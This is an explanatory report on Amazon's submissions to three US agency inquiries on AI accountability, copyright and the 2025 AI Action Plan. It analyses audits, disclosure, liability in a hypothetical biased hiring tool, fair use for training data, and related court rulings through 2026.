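# Amazon's comments to US agencies on AI accountability, copyright and the AI Action Plan

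## What did the three agencies ask, and what was at stake for Amazon?

Between 2023 and 2025, three US agencies asked the public for its views on artificial intelligence (AI), and Amazon responded to all three. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked in 2023 how to hold companies accountable for their AI systems. Later that year, the Copyright Office asked how copyright law should treat AI. In early 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) collected suggestions for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Amazon builds AI models, rents out the computers that run them, uses AI in its shops and warehouses, and owns a publishing business and a film studio, so each inquiry concerned several of its businesses.

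### Requests for comment

In a request for comment, an agency publicly invites anyone to submit written views. The Copyright Office called its request a "notice of inquiry", and OSTP called its own a "request for information". The agency publishes its questions in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and sets a deadline. It usually posts the answers online, where rivals, journalists and campaigners can read them.

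Agency staff are the main readers of these comments. An employee read every comment in the accountability inquiry, according to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), NTIA's report on the inquiry. An agency has no duty to follow the comments it reads. OSTP's questions appeared in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which promised respondents only that their comments would be "taken into consideration". Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution. A company isn't bound by its comment either, and can change its position at any time.

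When an agency proposes a binding regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to consider the relevant comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if it fails to. None of the three agencies was proposing a regulation, so this duty did not apply. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, invokes the Act to argue that similarities between company comments and the finished Action Plan are no coincidence. But the Act's duty does not cover a policy document like the Action Plan, and similarities alone cannot prove that comments from Amazon or any other company influenced it.

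### The three inquiries

NTIA, part of the Department of Commerce, is the president's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy. It can study issues and recommend policy, but it cannot fine an AI company or order it to open its systems to inspection. On 13 April 2023 it published a notice in the Federal Register (2023) requesting comments on AI accountability by 12 June. NTIA uses that term for making those who build or use AI show that the technology deserves trust, and face consequences when it does not. The 34 questions dealt largely with audits, which check an AI system against stated claims or criteria, and related tools such as certification. NTIA asked what companies should test before and after they release a system, whether the law should require audits or licences, and what the federal government's role should be.

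NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments shortly after the deadline and later reported over 1,440 unique submissions. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations. Industry, including trade associations, made up about 48% of the organisations, or about 84, so Amazon's comment was one of a fairly small group of corporate submissions.

NTIA concentrated on AI developers and deployers, which it regarded as the most relevant targets for policy, although anyone in the chain, including the end user, can cause harm. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer puts it to use with customers, staff or the public. If a bank runs a customer service chatbot on a model trained by another firm, the bank is the deployer and the other firm is the developer. NTIA left copyright almost entirely to the Copyright Office, which had opened its own inquiry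 by the time NTIA's report came out.

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law, while the courts decide who has infringed. On 30 August 2023, it published a notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023), under docket number 2023-6. The Office asked for views on the use of copyrighted works as training data (the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns), how much developers should disclose about those works, and the legal status of what AI systems produce. Comments were first due by 18 October and replies by 15 November, but the Office extended these deadlines to 30 October and 6 December, announcing the last extension on 15 November (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). It received over 10,000 comments in total, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence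 Study* page.

Much of the argument over training data turns on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four statutory factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value

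No single factor decides whether a use is fair. The Copyright Office had already considered a narrower version of the AI training question in 2021, during its regular review of exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Register of Copyrights found that existing case law did not make all text and data mining fair use, and recommended a narrow exemption for researchers who needed to examine large numbers of works. The Office later reached a similarly divided view of generative AI. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, the Office concluded that some training will qualify as fair use and some will not.

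The Copyright Office already had a firmer position on AI outputs before it asked for comments. It registers only human authorship. For a graphic novel with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, it accepted copyright in the human author's text and in the arrangement of words and images, but not in the pictures themselves.

OSTP advises the president on science and technology and has no regulatory power over AI companies. Its request of 6 February 2025 followed an executive order of 23 January that directed the administration to write an AI Action Plan. OSTP invited "priority policy actions" on any relevant topic instead of setting numbered questions, and listed twenty topics, including data centres, energy, chips, procurement, intellectual property, export controls, and regulation and governance. The plan had the narrower purpose of sustaining American "AI dominance" and keeping "unnecessarily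 burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. OSTP started from the view that the previous administration had burdened AI companies too much, whereas NTIA had asked how to make them accountable.

Answers were due by 15 March 2025 and limited to fifteen pages. In April, the White House (2025) announced the publication of over 10,000 of them. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, ran the process for OSTP. It gives the exact number as 10,068, which excludes duplicates and submissions that did not address the request.

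Regulation raised the issue of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can write preemption into a statute, and courts can also find it where a state law conflicts with a federal one. An action plan cannot displace state law on its own. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures that March. Most state bills never become law, so companies would face fewer rules than that count suggests. Still, a business that operates nationwide has reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. The effect of preemption on such a business would depend on whether Congress replaced the state laws with a federal standard or simply removed them.

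### Amazon's filings

The filing to OSTP is the best documented of the three. Dinesh cites it as *Comments of Amazon*, followed by the title of the request, and gives its file name as Amazon-AI-RFI-2025. The citations run to page 6, so the document is six to fifteen pages long if Amazon kept to the fifteen-page limit. NITRD filed it under the request's Federal Register citation, 90 FR 9088; the think tank New America (2025) put the docket name NSF_FRDOC_0001 at the head of its own response. The signatory and exact date are not established. The contents are known second-hand, from the few phrases Dinesh quotes and a summary in the trade publication PYMNTS, *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

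The date, signatory and length of Amazon's two comments from 2023 are unconfirmed. The accountability comment is in docket NTIA-2023-0005, and the copyright comment is in the docket listed as COLC-2023-0006 on the government's comment website.

Two other documents from 2025 are easy to confuse with Amazon's answer on the Action Plan. AI Progress (2025), a coalition that names Amazon and the AI company Anthropic among its members, sent OSTP its own letter on 14 March, emphasizing existing copyright law. A coalition letter shows what its members were willing to be associated with, so it is weaker evidence of a company's position than a comment the company signed. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) reported in June that Amazon had also answered a separate OSTP request about the national plan for AI research and development.

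Amazon had been writing to federal agencies about AI for several years by then. In 2018, Steven Block of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, commented on an earlier version of the research plan (NITRD, *AI RFI Responses*, 2018). He called commercial cloud essential to sharing large data sets and asked that privacy policy not hamper AI research. Amazon (2019) then wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, in favour of a framework "both voluntary and customizable" that would describe good practice instead of fixing technical standards. The company wanted the United States to lead in international standards bodies and NIST to develop better benchmarks and set priorities among them by risk. It added that NIST would need commercial cloud, which AWS sells, for the testing. Amazon also warned that governments could impede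 the adoption of AI with conflicting standards. In January 2023 NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the general kind of instrument Amazon had requested. Three months later, NTIA took its definition of trustworthy AI from that framework when it opened the first of the three inquiries.

### Amazon's interests

AWS gives Amazon a stake in almost any policy that affects how much computing the country builds. In a statement welcoming the published Action Plan, Amazon said it had invested more than $156 billion in data centre infrastructure since 2011. The government is also a customer, and in November 2025 AWS announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for federal agencies, according to Fox Business' *Amazon to invest up to $50B to build AI infrastructure*. Hill (2025) reported in *Amazon to expand AI & supercomputing infrastructure for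 US government agencies* that the project would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, including in the regions that AWS reserves for secret and top secret work.

Those agencies will be able to use both Amazon's own Nova models and Claude, Anthropic's model family. In September 2023, a few weeks before comments were due at the Copyright Office, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It therefore profits from Anthropic's growth as a shareholder and cloud supplier while competing with it as a developer. The two companies also lobby separately. In its own comment to OSTP, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips, which a cloud company with customers abroad has reasons to be warier of.

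Amazon already does some of the testing that NTIA asked about. In a transparency report on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Amazon describes how its staff, automated tools and outside specialists attack its most advanced models to look for weaknesses, including any ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A legal duty to test would therefore be less of a burden for Amazon than for a developer starting from nothing. The size of the added burden would depend on who chose the tester and who saw the results.

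Amazon is also a very large deployer of AI. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit*, its statement for a summit on AI safety, lists uses including product recommendations, warehouse robot routes, supply forecasts, delivery drones, and the voice assistant Alexa, which runs on more than 30 machine learning systems. United for Respect (2026), a campaign group for retail workers, published a shareholder proposal for an independent council, made up mainly of hourly workers, to review the AI that Amazon uses in hiring, scheduling, discipline, pay and dismissal. The proposal is advocacy and does not establish how far software makes any of these decisions, but it identifies where accountability rules would reach furthest into Amazon's own operations, because a mistaken dismissal can deprive someone of a livelihood, a far greater harm than a poor product recommendation.

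AI was still not the centre of Amazon's lobbying. Dinesh calculates from disclosure records that the company spent $84.5 million on federal lobbying between 2020 and mid-2025, second only to Meta among eight leading AI companies. Of the 108 bills it lobbied on in 2024, seven mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes in the title. Seven is a minimum, because a search of titles misses AI provisions inside larger bills and bills on energy or defence spending that matter a great deal to a cloud company.

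The interests of Amazon's businesses conflict most visibly over copyright. The company sells other publishers' books, publishes its own, and has owned the film studio MGM since 2022. A broad reading of fair use would help the people who train Nova and protect the investment in Anthropic, but it would also let rival developers train on Amazon's films and books without paying. Amazon's bookselling business depends on publishers who were angry about such unpaid use. The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) declared "forceful opposition" to what some technology companies and their investors had told the Copyright Office. Three YouTube creators have since accused Amazon, in a proposed class action, of scraping millions of videos to train its video model Nova Reel. Amazon asked a federal court in Seattle to dismiss the case in June 2026. *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit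 Rests On 'Guesswork'* (Varona, 2026) reported that the company calls the allegations "entirely speculative". The Office also asked about outputs, and there the studio would benefit from a rule that favors AI use, because it would want copyright in any film it made with AI tools, whoever had trained them.

Amazon both develops and deploys AI, so the effect of accountability rules on its businesses would depend on which role the rules made responsible. If the law made deployers responsible for checking a system where they use it, much of the work would pass from AWS to its customers, but Amazon's warehouses and shops would have to do it too. If developers were mainly responsible, AWS would have to test its models more and tell customers more about them, and it might share the blame when a customer used one badly.

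## What did Amazon say about audits, disclosure and liability?

Amazon's positions in its 2023 comment to NTIA are unconfirmed, including whether it wanted audits to be voluntary and whom it wanted to hold liable for harm. NTIA's report on the inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), cites Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and Salesforce by name, but its chapters on disclosure, evaluation and liability do not cite Amazon's comment. Those chapters mention the company only through Ring, its doorbell camera business, which a footnote lists among cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, acted against algorithms built on unlawfully obtained data.

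### Amazon's other statements

In its 2019 letter to NIST, Amazon asked the agency not to duplicate existing information technology standards in its voluntary AI framework. It gave the example of NIST's catalogue of privacy controls, whose underlying principles include "accountability, audit, and risk management", and wrote that Amazon and AWS look to such standards when they develop AI services. Those controls concern how an organisation collects, limits and protects personal information, so they are no substitute for a test of discrimination. A hiring tool could satisfy all of them and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

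In July 2023, less than six weeks after NTIA's deadline, Amazon was one of seven companies that made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. According to Goodman's summary, the companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find weaknesses), share information about risks with one another and the government, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety tests, limitations and effects on fairness. Amazon therefore accepted a good deal of testing and disclosure in principle, though not necessarily as legal requirements. A company may make voluntary commitments partly to avoid such requirements.

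### AI Service Cards

Amazon discloses information about its AI mainly through AI Service Cards, public documents that each describe the intended uses, limits and performance of one AI service. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*, David Zapolsky, Amazon's top lawyer, wrote that all companies should be transparent about how they develop and deploy AI, and offered the cards as an example. Amazon writes the cards for AWS customers, who are usually deployers or build products for them. A job applicant whose application passes through one of those products is unlikely to know that the card exists.

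The term also appears in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), the business lobby's comment on the inquiry. According to Goodman, the Chamber wanted AI Service Cards that the "average person" could understand. The Chamber may have borrowed the idea from Amazon, but its comment is not evidence that Amazon asked NTIA to adopt the cards as a national format.

Many developers publish similar documents. A model card describes a single model, while a system card describes how several models and other components work together on a task. AWS sells finished services, so its cards are closer to system cards. Suppose the card for a text analysis service listed summarizing documents as an intended use, gave accuracy figures for several languages, and advised customers to have a person review important decisions. A customer could then rule out a language in which the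 service performed badly, or plan its own tests before relying on the service for something the card did not cover.

The customer would still be relying on Amazon's word. An independent auditor could repeat the tests, try harder documents, and look for poor results the company had left out. Goodman recommends that audits also examine the quality and origin of the data, the company's internal controls, and whether the system had been reviewed by someone with enough authority who was not directly involved in developing or running it. The simplest audit checks only whether a system performs as claimed. Auditors can often answer yes or no, and consumer protection law already offers remedies for false claims. For example, the FTC has taken action against companies that claimed their phone apps could detect melanoma from pictures of moles. A published card would give an auditor or regulator specific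 claims to check.

Even a thorough audit of an AWS service would not show how a customer's product behaves. The customer might fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), use it for an unintended purpose, or apply it to people very different from those in the tests.

Cards are also hard to compare, because each company decides what to include. Goodman points out that Meta listed the percentage of training data from each source for its first LLaMA model, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training method. Readers cannot easily tell whether such gaps reflect the technology or a management decision. A standard format would make omissions easier to spot, and many commenters supported one. Copyright owners have their own reasons for wanting training data disclosed.

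### Independent audits

NTIA (2023) asked for measures that would give outsiders "reliable evidence" that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. Commenters disagreed about whether independent auditors could supply that evidence yet, and whether the law should require companies to hire them.

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argued that third-party audits of AI were unreliable. It said nobody could be sure that an auditor was qualified, because there were no agreed criteria and no professional bodies to enforce ethical standards. Companies could pick auditors whose methods and scope suited them. Without common standards, two auditors could also measure the same system against different benchmarks and reach different results. BSA wanted federal law to require developers and deployers to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses instead. In an impact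 assessment, a company examines the likely harms of its own system and what it has done about them.

BSA also opposed making companies publish these assessments, arguing that staff would look less hard for problems if the public could read the findings. Goodman accepts that outside pressure can discourage rigorous self-examination but doubts that internal assessments are enough, because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

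Consumer Reports (2023) wanted the law to put duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It argued that checks on AI systems can prevent harm before it spreads, whereas an individual's legal rights usually help only after the damage is done. It said checks can also protect the public where a ban would be too blunt, but that they would work only if companies had to publish the results, regulators and courts enforced the rules, and individuals had their own way to hold businesses to account. Its clearest difference from BSA is that it wanted the results published. A rejected job applicant cannot use a confidential assessment as evidence, though it may help the company improve its product.

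The privacy group EPIC supported stronger oversight but was sceptical of audits. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), it told NTIA that the federal government had reached a "critical moment". Two months later, EPIC, Accountable Tech and the AI Now Institute published a joint framework, which Goodman quotes at length. The groups predicted that self-regulation would fail, as would rules that relied mainly on audits, especially audits by a company's own staff or paid contractors. They thought such rules would strengthen the largest companies, burden small ones and make enforcement harder. They proposed making companies prove that their products were not harmful, so that injured users and short-staffed regulators would not have to prove harm.

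Both BSA and the civil society groups worried about companies choosing their own auditors. BSA therefore argued against relying on audits yet, while EPIC wanted tougher public oversight. BSA identified a real weakness, but a government can address it by setting standards and certifying auditors. The auditing profession could take a long time to mature by itself, since companies have little reason to buy demanding audits that nobody requires.

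Commenters also disagreed about the cost of audits. The Chamber of Commerce put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Certification Working Group called it modest compared with the cost of developing AI. Mandatory audits might help Amazon compete with smaller rivals, which could less easily afford them, even if Amazon would rather not have audits required.

### A discriminatory hiring tool

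Suppose that a software firm uses a language model supplied by AWS to build a tool that ranks job applications, and sells the tool to an employer. The tool passes 150 of 500 male applicants (30%) and 90 of 500 female applicants (18%) to the next stage, so the women's pass rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under a long-used rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination but not proof, because the employer may be able to show that the selection criteria are necessary for the job.

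Each party could have looked for the problem, but none could see all of it:

| Party | What it could test | What it might lack |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Whether the model scores identical applications differently when only the name or gender changes | Knowledge of the job, the applicants and the firm's changes to the model |
| Software firm | The finished tool, including its scoring rules and any extra training | Details of Amazon's training data, and of each employer's applicants |
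| Employer | Pass rates among its real applicants, month by month | Knowledge of how the model and the tool work |
| Independent auditor | Pass rates, and their causes if it has access to the model and tool | Access to the systems, or data on applicants' sex and race |

The employer's checks matter even if AWS and the software firm have done theirs properly. As Goodman explains, an employer may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. Applicants can differ from the existing staff whose records trained a tool, and both the applicants and the job can change over time. An auditor needs only the tool's inputs and outputs to find unequal results, but would usually need more access to find out why. The software firm would need to know the cause to fix the tool.

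Existing law covers much of this case. In April 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and two other federal agencies said their legal powers apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. The employer is the most obvious defendant because it made the hiring decisions. But rejected applicants may have trouble bringing a claim if they don't know the employer used AI or can't get the evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told NTIA that companies that develop AI are not always recognized as covered by civil rights law. The developers, who know the most about the tool, could therefore be the hardest to sue.

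How Amazon would divide the blame is unconfirmed. Salesforce, another large supplier of AI tools to businesses, made the argument most favourable to companies in AWS's position. It told NTIA that it often sells general tools with a low-risk purpose, and that the customer decides how to use them and knows what the affected people have been told. On that view, AWS would have to give its customer an accurate account of the model, and the software firm, the employer or both would be responsible for the discrimination. The argument is weaker if AWS knew that the model treated men and women differently and didn't warn its customers.

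Consumer Reports wanted rules that would give developers their own duties, so that they could not simply shift responsibility to the employer. The framework EPIC helped write would go further and make companies show that their products were safe. This would be a reasonable demand of the software firm, which sells its tool for one purpose. It would be much harder for AWS to meet, since customers can use a general model in thousands of ways that Amazon has not foreseen.

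Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, proposed assigning liability to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Liability would then depend on where the bias came from. AWS would bear more of the blame if its model was already biased, and the software firm would bear more if it introduced the bias by fine-tuning the model on the records of a mostly male workforce. The employer would be more at fault if it used the tool for a job it was not designed for, or ignored the falling pass rate for women. This seems the fairest of the proposals, but it is also the hardest to apply, because tracing the cause would require records from all three companies.

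Amazon would have a smaller role if the software firm had trained its own model and only rented Amazon's computers. Amazon sells AWS services both to customers who build their own models and to customers who want ready-made ones, so a single rule for "cloud providers" would treat very different cases alike.

### NTIA's recommendations and their fate

Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, said of the consequences of AI, "It can't just be the end user's responsibility," and added that developers and deployers need to share it, according to Communications Daily (2024). He also cited the Energy Star label for efficient appliances as an example of how government can help consumers find products they can trust.

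NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published on 27 March 2024, made eight recommendations. The most contentious was that federal agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI "as needed", using their existing powers or new ones. Some systems would need an evaluation or certificate before release, and further checks afterwards. The report also recommended that agencies help write guidelines for audits and qualifications for auditors, which would address part of BSA's complaint.

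Which systems would need audits depended on the definition of high risk. Davidson told reporters that it would differ by sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). If the government classed systems by use, the hiring tool would probably count as high risk, but the general model underneath it might not. Some commenters wanted extra scrutiny for the most capable models regardless of use, which would apply directly to developers such as Amazon.

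NTIA favoured disclosure in standard, plain-language formats, such as model cards, system cards and "nutrition labels" for AI. Amazon's cards were already a step towards this, but a standard format would leave the company less free to choose what they contained. NTIA thought this work could proceed without legislation.

NTIA was most cautious about liability. It recommended that agencies work with interested parties on applying existing rules to AI and adding to them where needed. Goodman lists the unresolved questions, including whether companies should pay for harm even when they have taken reasonable care, and whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. The report leaves these questions to courts, agencies and legislatures, so the three companies in the hiring case could not have used it to work out how to divide liability.

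NTIA also recommended that federal suppliers adopt sound practices for managing AI risks in their contract work, which would have applied to AWS. It called for federal support for the computing and cloud infrastructure needed to evaluate AI, and AWS could have sold that infrastructure.

NTIA clearly went beyond the voluntary framework that Amazon had requested in 2019, but where it departed from Amazon's comment is unconfirmed. Goodman argues that voluntary guidelines can describe how to measure a risk without setting an acceptable level, and that only legal requirements can set and enforce such limits.

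The recommendations had no legal force, and several built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, less than ten months after the report. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NTIA had welcomed the institute as an important step for research on testing. Some of the approach survived in the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden-era guidance but still told agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them and to assess their effects. It is unconfirmed how many of the eight recommendations agencies had carried out by late 2026.

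## What did Amazon say about training AI on copyrighted works?

Amazon's position in the Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry is also unconfirmed, including its views on fair use, licensing, letting copyright owners opt out of training, disclosure of training data, liability for infringing outputs, copyright in AI-assisted works and the need for new laws. Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023) lists OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI, Anthropic and Google among the companies whose comments were released that autumn. The fair use chapter of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites all six companies but no comment from Amazon. Neither source confirms that Amazon filed under its own name.

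Amazon appears in that chapter as a defendant in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007). An appeals court held that Google could show thumbnail pictures in its search results, some of which Amazon also displayed. The court reasoned that a search engine turns a picture into a pointer to information. AI developers rely on this line of cases, but a search engine does not produce new pictures that compete with the originals.

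### The AI Progress letter

The coalition letter sent to OSTP in March 2025 is the most detailed statement on training that carries Amazon's name. AI Progress (2025) listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The coalition argued that developers need large and varied datasets because a model learns statistical patterns across many works. Training converts the works into numbers and uses those numbers to adjust the model, and the purpose of training is not to reproduce the works. The coalition therefore called training "transformative", which in copyright law means the copier has a new purpose. It also said models do not replace the original works in the market. It compared training to earlier copying that courts had excused, such as Google's scanning of millions of books to make them searchable. The coalition wanted policymakers to affirm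 that training on publicly available works is fair use.

This request is hard to reconcile with the coalition's praise for the flexibility of fair use. The doctrine is flexible because judges apply it to the facts of each case, whereas the coalition wanted one answer for training in general. "Publicly available" is also very broad, and the U.S. Copyright Office notes that it may mean only that something is on the internet. For example, the Pile, a well-known training dataset, included 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing source.

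The coalition also warned that AI development could move to countries with friendlier laws, and named Japan and Singapore. Both have conditional exceptions for data analysis. Singapore requires lawful access to the work. Japan's exception does not apply if the user's purpose is even partly to let people enjoy the work's expression, or if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

AI Progress called a statutory licence for training unworkable. Such a licence would let any developer use copyrighted works on terms set by law, usually for a fee. The coalition said the system would have to pay royalties on billions of works, including some with several owners and some whose owners are unknown. If developers paid $1 billion a year for 2 billion works, the average payment would be 50 cents per work, before the cost of finding the owners. This objection is strong against a licence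 for the whole internet but weaker for recorded music, because record companies already keep ownership records and license songs in bulk. They told the Copyright Office that they could license training voluntarily.

The coalition also opposed laws that would force developers to disclose their training data. It said that how developers choose and prepare data is confidential know-how that foreign competitors could exploit. It asked for a ban on government efforts to make companies hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. However, a law could require developers to summarize their sources without handing over the datasets. Without any disclosure, authors may be unable to find out whether a developer used their books.

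Amazon's own published statements overlap with the letter only on disclosure. The voluntary AI Service Cards and David Zapolsky's call for transparency are compatible with the coalition's position if companies choose how much to reveal about their data.

### The four fair use factors

Developers download works, convert and filter them, and copy them to fast storage. During training, the software repeatedly predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more likely. News/Media Alliance (2023), which represents news publishers, told the Copyright Office that comments from both sides left little question that developers copy protected works. A developer without a licence therefore usually needs fair use as a defence.

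**Purpose of the use.** The Supreme Court made it harder to rely on a transformative purpose in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and decades later his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court considered the licence separately from the making of the portrait. It found that the magazine used the portrait for much the same purpose as the photograph, and that Warhol's new style did not by itself make the use transformative.

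Anthropic told the Copyright Office that the law had long accepted the kind of transformative use involved in training Claude. The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents copyright owners, replied that a transformative purpose often led courts to find fair use before the Warhol ruling, but was far less certain to do so afterwards.

The two sides also disagreed about what a model learns. Meta compared its models to an author who learns by reading many books. The Authors Guild (2023) answered that machines can memorize, mimic and mass-produce books on a scale no human could. The Association of American Publishers argued that training extracts authors' choice and order of words, which is what copyright protects. The Copyright Office largely agreed with the authors and publishers on this point. It added that even a human student could not claim fair use for copying a whole library.

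However, the U.S. Copyright Office thought that training a general model on a large, diverse dataset would often be transformative. A model that corrects grammar or translates emails serves a very different purpose from the novels in its training data. How transformative the training is also depends on how the developer uses the model. Training a music model to generate new songs is "at best, modestly transformative", because the songs compete for the same listeners, but training it to remove distortion from recordings is more transformative. On this view, Amazon would have a better defence for a Nova model that sorts customer complaints than for Nova Reel, which generates videos.

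Commercial use would probably count against Amazon, because it sells access to its models. Courts ask whether the copier profits from a work without paying the customary price, so commercial use would count less if no such price exists. The Office also thought that knowingly training on pirated works should count against a developer but should not decide the case on its own.

Copying novels, films and songs is harder to justify than copying computer code or factual articles. Most large datasets contain both kinds of material, and the nature of the works is a factor that seldom decides a case.

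**Amount copied.** Developers normally copy whole works, which tends to count against fair use. Google copied whole books for its search engine because full-text search was impossible without them, and it showed users no more than three short snippets of a book per search. The Office considered whole copies less clearly justified for AI than for Google's search engine, but possibly reasonable if the purpose is transformative and little of the material appears in the model's output.

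Language models sometimes reproduce text from their training data when their developers don't intend it. Researchers found that one model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, a dataset of more than 200 million documents. Developers can block requests for copyrighted text or filter it out of the answers, though the two sides dispute how well these safeguards work. Amazon's case on this factor would therefore depend partly on what its products output after training.

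The simplest harm to a work's market is a lost sale, when someone gets a close copy from a model instead of buying the original. The Office argued that courts should also consider "market dilution", in which AI output reduces the income from human work without closely copying any particular work.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription service, illustrates how dilution could work. It pays many authors from a shared fund according to how many of their pages subscribers read. Suppose one month's fund is $10 million and subscribers read 2 billion pages. Each page earns half a cent, so an author with a million pages read receives $5,000. If subscribers also read 500 million pages of AI-written books and the fund does not grow, the rate falls to 0.4 cents and the author receives $4,000 for the same million pages.

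Meta argued that the fourth factor does not cover this kind of competition. Copyright does not normally protect novelists from rivals who have read their books and write in the same genre. The Office acknowledged it was in "uncharted territory", but thought the speed and scale of AI made the threat serious. Its theory fits the wording of the statute, which refers to any effect on the market for a work or on its value. But it is difficult to prove how much of an author's loss came from training on copyrighted books, since a model trained only on licensed text could also flood the market.

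Lost licence fees are another possible harm. Copyright owners could claim to have lost a fee from any unpaid use, so courts count only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Such a market already existed for some material. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press archive in 2023, and the picture agency Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing that year. But Meta pointed out that nobody could find and negotiate with the owners of countless online reviews and casual posts. The Office accepted both points, taking the view that unlicensed training is harder to defend where suitable licences are available and easier where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. AI Progress's letter argued against statutory licences but did not address the voluntary deals, which are some of the publishers' best evidence.

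### Infringing outputs and AI-assisted works

The Office left liability for infringing outputs to a planned fourth part of its study. The issue matters to AWS because its customers use its models to generate outputs and build products. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend users of its Copilot assistant against copyright suits, and AWS makes a similar promise for its Nova models in its service terms. These promises determine who pays a customer's costs, but a copyright owner could still sue the customer, the developer or both.

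In the second part of its study, published in January 2025, the Office concluded that existing law could deal with copyright in AI-assisted works. It kept its rule that copyright protects only human authorship, and said that writing prompts is not enough by itself to qualify. A film from Amazon's studio could therefore have copyright in its human-written script and its editing, while a scene generated entirely by a model might have none. But in the first part of the study, in 2024, the Office had proposed a new federal law against unauthorized digital replicas of people's voices and appearance.

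### Court rulings in 2025 and 2026

The Office's analysis does not bind the courts, and judges have disagreed about parts of it. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI developers.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. He also held that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought, but had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. He rejected the market dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would lead to more competing books.

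Judge Vince Chhabria took dilution much more seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Authors with better evidence could therefore win a similar case.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It set no precedent on training, but it showed that a company can win on training itself and still pay heavily for how it obtained the data. As an Anthropic shareholder, Amazon has a financial interest in the outcome.

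The same article reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against an AI company in September 2026. It held that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, when it trained a competing search tool on them. The trial judge had reached the same result in 2025 because the tool had the same purpose as Westlaw, even though ROSS did not show the summaries to its users. The appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so its ruling does not settle whether training models like Nova is fair use. The ruling also does not bind courts in California or Washington state, where Amazon is based.

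AI Progress had said that training must ultimately count as fair use "as a matter of law". None of these rulings goes that far. Alsup's comes closest, but it depended partly on how Anthropic had obtained the books.

### Amazon's licences and lawsuits

Amazon has paid for some of its training data. In May 2025, eleven weeks after the coalition's letter, The New York Times announced that Amazon would license its journalism, along with recipes from NYT Cooking and sports coverage from The Athletic. The agreement lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its own models on the material. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year. The Times was already suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission.

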